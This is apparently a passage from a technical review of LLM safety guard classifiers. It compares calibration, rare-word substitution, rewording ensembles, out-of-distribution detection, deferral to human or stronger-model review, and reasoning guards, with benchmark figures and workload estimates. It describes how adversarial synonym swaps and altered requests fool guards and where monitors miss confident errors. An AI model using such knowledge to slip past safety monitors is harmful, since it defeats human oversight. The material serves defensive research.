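WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so d for an empty text is −5.3 and the correction adds 5.3 to every logit difference. This raises an unsafe score of 0.01 to 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the correction is equivalent to lowering the threshold for the original scores to 0.005. Contextual calibration can therefore change many verdicts, unlike temperature scaling.

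Liu and colleagues found that it lowered the average ECE for requests in five of six guards, for example from 28.5% to 25.8% in Llama Guard and from 22.9% to 20.0% in Llama Guard 2. In WildGuard, it raised the average from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% or less on two datasets that contain only harmful requests, where a push towards "unsafe" can only help, but it rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where most requests are harmless.

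For replies, contextual calibration made seven of nine guards worse, and MD-Judge's error rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. Temperature scaling improved eight of the nine, though mostly by less than 4 points. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest and used the same value throughout. In an additional test, a temperature fitted on 100 examples resembling the test data worked better. On requests that attack programs had altered, contextual calibration reduced the average error over six guards from 50.8% to 43.9%, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 49.1%. Those requests were harmful, so a push towards "unsafe" should again help.

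Batch calibration estimates the guard's bias from its average score on a batch of real, unlabelled texts instead of from an empty text. If a dialect raises every score, an operator could subtract the dialect's average, but that average also depends on how many of the texts are unsafe. On the two sets with only harmful requests, the method corrected high scores as if they were bias, which raised WildGuard's error from 4.4% to 25.2% on one set and from 6.3% to 30.6% on the other.

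### Replacing rare words before scoring

Rewriting can change the evidence a guard receives, which no adjustment of its scores can do. An early method for word-level changes comes from Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. They had noticed that programs which fool classifiers by swapping in synonyms tend to swap in rarer words. Their method reverses the swap:

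1. Find every word whose frequency in the classifier's training data is below a limit.
2. For each one, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors.
3. Replace the word with the most frequent of these candidates, if that candidate is more frequent than the original.
4. Score the new text. If the probability of the label originally chosen has fallen by more than a set amount, treat the text as suspicious.

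In one example, a classifier rated "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. After a program changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", the classifier rated the phrase negative with 56.3% confidence. The method restored both common words, which brought back the original score. The probability of "negative" fell by about 0.56, a clear warning that the wording had been altered.

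Mozes and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The method detected 76% to 92% of successful changes in long reviews and 57% to 75% in single sentences, depending on the program that made them. The replacements raised accuracy on long reviews altered by the two most advanced programs from 48% to 81% and from 41% to 75%. Choosing the most common candidate mattered a great deal. One program had cut an older, weaker classifier's accuracy to 10.7%. Replacing only unknown words with randomly chosen related words raised it to 21.3%, while the frequency-guided method raised it to 68.5%.

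The method also wrongly flagged 9% of unaltered long reviews and 11% of unaltered sentences. If one text in a hundred had been altered and the method caught 76% of those, only about one flag in thirteen would be correct. People who habitually use rare words would probably trigger more flags than average. Rare vocabulary is a poor sign of intent to deceive, because the largest drop in word frequency came from a control program that picked words and synonyms at random. Even leaving out substitutes that never occurred in training, its replacements were about 25 times rarer than the original words, compared with 12 times for one of the two most advanced programs.

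The replacements can also change the meaning. Nearest neighbours among word vectors are often related words rather than synonyms. If the method replaced the name of a rare medicine with that of a common one, the guard would score a different question from the one the user asked. Scoring the rewritten text but sending the original to the language model limits the harm, but the score can still be wrong. On unaltered texts, the replacements reduced accuracy by 0.2 points for long reviews and 1.8 for single sentences, perhaps because a sentence has fewer other words to reveal the meaning.

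A large current guard model probably benefits less, since it has usually learned what rare words mean. Mozes and colleagues didn't test the method on safety classifiers, and it doesn't change syntax, dialect or style. A language model could instead rewrite the whole text in plain words, but it could also soften a threat or leave out the detail that made a request harmful.

### Averaging over several rewordings

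A guard can also score the original together with several rewordings and average the logit differences. If wording adds independent noise with standard deviation s to each version, the noise in the average of k versions has standard deviation s/√k. The table gives the chance that a guard misses an unsafe text at a threshold of 0.5 when the noise is normally distributed with s = 2. The guard's average logit difference over all possible wordings is 1 in the middle column, which is on the correct side of the threshold, and −1 in the last column.

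| Versions averaged | Missed, average on the correct side | Missed, average on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 16% | 84% |
| 16 | 2% | 98% |

Averaging over several phrasings of a request removes errors caused by a single phrasing, but if the guard misclassifies most of the phrasings, averaging makes the error more certain. The phrasings also aren't fully independent, because the model that rewrites the request tends to favor certain wording and may keep the unusual word that caused the error.

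Another way to combine the scores is to flag a text if any version reaches the threshold. This improves recall, but if each of five versions independently had a 1% chance of a false positive, 4.9% of harmless texts would be flagged. A single extreme score affects the median less than the mean. Pinneri and Louizos compared the two only as training targets, and there appears to be no published test of either in a running guard.

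Rewording a request takes far longer than scoring the extra versions, because a model has to generate each rewording token by token. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that on one graphics processor, a model with 3 billion parameters took about 10 seconds to generate 238 tokens, while a guard with 2 billion parameters scored a text in 0.07 seconds. At that speed, a single 100-token rewording takes about 4 seconds, about as long as the guard needs to score 60 texts. Averaging scores over rewordings of every request would be hard to justify, though it may be practical for the few requests with scores near the threshold.

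### Recognising unfamiliar text

A system could also look for texts unlike those the guard was trained on. One measure is the average log-probability of a text's tokens under a language model:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A text's average log-probability (using natural logs) is −3.0 if each token has a probability of 1/20, and −7.6 if each has a probability of 1/2,000. Averaging over the tokens keeps long texts from looking improbable just because they are long. However, the measure reflects the language model's general training text, not the labelled safety examples, so a text can be quite probable and still be new to the classifier.

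Distance in the guard's own activations comes closer to the question. If the activation vectors of the training texts have the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance of a new vector h is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's representation h lies from the mean of the training texts, relative to how much those texts vary in that direction. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, with no correlation between the two. A text 2 units from the mean along the first axis has a distance of 1, while a text 2 units away along the second has a distance of 4. This measure fails when a guard represents an unfamiliar text much like a familiar one, which is also when the guard's verdict is most likely to be both wrong and confident.

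Neither measure shows whether a text is unsafe, because a harmful request can be in familiar plain English and a harmless one in an unfamiliar dialect. Suppose 2% of a million requests are in unfamiliar wording, and one request in a thousand is unsafe whatever its wording. Blocking all 20,000 unfamiliar requests would stop 20 unsafe ones, refuse 19,980 harmless ones, and miss the other 980 unsafe ones. Unfamiliar wording is therefore a reason to check the classifier's verdict more carefully, but not to refuse the request.

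A system can instead learn where in representation space a guard makes errors. *CorrectGuard* trained a small neural network on text embeddings and each guard's verdict to predict whether the verdict was right. On datasets left out of training, its predictions separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones with an average AUROC of about 0.7 for each of three guards, which is useful but far from reliable. The datasets differed in topic as well as wording.

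### Deferring doubtful verdicts

With deferral, the guard decides only the cases where its confidence is high enough, and a person or a stronger model decides the rest. Na tested this with ResponseGuard, the 2-billion-parameter guard from the timing comparison, which judges text and images. The guard was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 4.3% that a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. Its verdicts were wrong in 17.2% of all cases, but in 5.5% of the cases that remained after it deferred the half with the lowest confidence. The error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% for text and from 20.1% to 8.4% for images.

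By these figures, about 71% of the deferred verdicts were right, so a reviewer who is right less often than that on these difficult cases would make the whole system worse. If the reviewer erred on 5% of them, the overall error rate would be about 5.3%. Na used standard benchmarks and no reworded pairs, so the result doesn't show how many errors caused by wording would end up in the deferred half.

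Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to make confidence more dependable by training for it. Their *UNIGUARD* method uses several versions of each case, such as a user's request, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions. For each version i, it compares the guard's confidence c with r, the average probability that the guard gives to the correct label on the other versions. It then adds this penalty:

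$$0.2\,\max(0,\; c_i - r_i - 0.05)^2 \;+\; 0.1\,\max(0,\; r_i - c_i - 0.05)^2$$

If c is 0.95 and r is 0.60, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30², or 0.018. If the values are swapped, the penalty is halved, because Pham and colleagues consider overconfidence the more harmful error.

The penalty is zero when a guard is confidently wrong about one wording of a text and confidently right about all the others, because c and r are both about 0.95. The method's two other losses have to correct that error. They are the ordinary classification loss and a contrastive loss that pulls the guard's internal representations of the same case together.

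On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, the guard trained with the penalty had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6% to 10%, compared with 25% to 38% without it. Using temperature scaling instead of the penalty gave 12% to 22%, and contextual calibration gave 10% to 19%. F1 barely differed. The benchmarks vary the form of the input more than its wording, but the results show that a correction learned on several versions of a case can carry over better than a single temperature fitted afterwards.

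Pham and colleagues also used development data to choose a deferral threshold, aiming to keep at least 80% of verdicts automatic. On the new benchmarks, 73% to 78% of the guard's verdicts stayed automatic, compared with only 34% to 42% for a version trained without the penalty. An operator using that version would have had more than twice the expected number of cases to review. Its automatic verdicts had a higher F1, for example 87.5% against 75.0% on one benchmark, but this is hard to interpret because they covered far fewer cases, presumably the easiest.

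### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Deferral can work without calibrated scores, as long as wrong verdicts tend to score lower than right ones. Suppose a model predicts that four equal-sized groups of verdicts are correct with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93, and the true shares are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Every prediction is too high, but deferring the lowest-scoring group still removes the most errors.

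*CorrectGuard* found roughly this pattern. A fine-tuned Phi-4 model that judged the verdicts of GPT-OSS Safeguard had an AUROC of 0.78 on datasets left out of training, despite the ECE of about 21% reported in the section on confidence. Across the three guards in the study, accepting every verdict automatically would have led to error rates of about 33% to 44%. With the best rankings, the operator could have accepted 24% to 36% of the verdicts while keeping errors among those accepted to at most 10%, or 38% to 52% with a limit of 15%. The ranking helps, but most verdicts would still need a second opinion under the 10% limit.

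In the same study, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, was prompted with ten labelled examples and correctly judged whether a verdict was right 76% to 84% of the time. The verdicts themselves were right 58% to 69% of the time. When a classifier chooses between only two labels, a system could reverse each verdict that GPT-5.4 judged wrong and so raise accuracy to 76% to 84%.

Because the probabilities are unreliable, the operator has to set the deferral threshold by checking labelled cases. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many cases the operator must check to have 95% assurance that at least 90% of the automatically accepted verdicts are right. If no errors turn up, 29 are enough, since 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05. If the true error rate is 5%, the operator needs 179 for an 80% chance of getting that assurance.

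Separate guarantees for many groups require many more checked verdicts. For fifty dialects or languages at once, the requirement rises to 450 per group, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate in those groups is 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407. An operator may never collect that many for a small language community. The guarantee also holds only for texts from the same distribution as the checked ones, so it doesn't cover a style that appears later.

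### The load for a million requests

Deferring half of all verdicts worked well on a benchmark, but it would overwhelm human reviewers in a typical service. Consider a million requests, 980,000 in ordinary wording and 20,000 in unfamiliar wording. Suppose a well-chosen threshold defers 2% of the ordinary ones and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, and each human review takes one minute.

| Rule | Human reviews | Hours of work |
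|---|---|---|
| Defer the least confident half | 500,000 | 8,333 |
| Defer 2% of ordinary and 20% of unfamiliar requests | 23,600 | 393 |
| The same, after a stronger model settles nine in ten | 2,360 | 39 |

One person could manage the last arrangement in a week. It resembles Anthropic's system, in which a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

Reviewers would rarely come across a missed unsafe request. Suppose 1,000 of the million requests are unsafe and the guard misses 100 of them, 60 with low confidence and 40 with high confidence. Under the second rule, reviewers would read about 390 requests for each missed one they found, and would never see the 40 high-confidence misses. Checking a small random sample of confident verdicts is the only way to estimate how many high-confidence misses there are.

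People who write in the unfamiliar style would also have their requests held up ten times as often as everyone else. This is better than wrongly refusing them, but it still puts them at a disadvantage because of their wording. Some operators can't use human reviewers at all because contracts or privacy rules forbid staff to read what users write, and *CorrectGuard* addresses these services. In a stricter setting, where models couldn't read the text either, the study used only a noisy binary fingerprint of it. With at most 10% errors, the operator could then accept 14% of one guard's verdicts and less than 2% of the verdicts from the other two.

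### Reasoning before the verdict

The stronger model in such a system could be a guard that writes out its reasoning first. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one, called ARBITER. It writes the best case for a harmless reading of the request and the best case for a harmful one, compares them, and then labels the request. If the label is unsafe, it also lists the phrases that led to it. In principle, this could help with unusual wording, because the guard would restate an odd request in its own words before labeling it.

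Islam and colleagues built ARBITER from Llama 3.1 8B and used the same model to generate the reasoning examples for training. The usual loss averages over all tokens, so with 300 tokens of reasoning and one token for the label, the label would get only about 0.3% of the weight. They instead average within each part of the output and add the averages using chosen weights, so the label counts for much more. They trained three versions, each on a different dataset, and report that ARBITER outperformed earlier guards with and without reasoning, most clearly on data from outside its training set. This result is encouraging for unfamiliar texts, although a new dataset differs in much more than wording.

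Other evidence suggests that the reasoning itself may contribute little. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), also by Na, compared guards built on the same base model that differed only in whether they reasoned before giving a label. A small guard without reasoning performed about as well as a far larger one that reasoned. According to the paper, either reasoning is unnecessary for this task or current benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help. Unusual wording might be one of the harder cases where it does help, but the comparison doesn't show whether that is so.

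In Na's later study, which included images, ResponseGuard had a slightly higher F1 than a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard on replies (77.3% against 76.6%) but a lower one on requests (75.9% against 78.7%). When Na had the reasoning guard write its reasoning again from scratch, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. The two guards had different base models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. ARBITER, which deliberately compares two readings, might also behave differently.

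Reasoning can also make confidence useless for deferral. A reasoning guard has usually stated its conclusion before it writes the label, so the label word is almost certain. In Na's test, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were practically 0 or 1. When the threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless texts, the guard's recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

Computing time is another reason to use such a guard as a second stage. At the speeds Na measured, ResponseGuard would take about 19 hours to give a million verdicts on one graphics processor, and the reasoning guard would take about 2,800 hours. If the reasoning guard judged only the 23,600 deferred requests, it would take about 66 hours.
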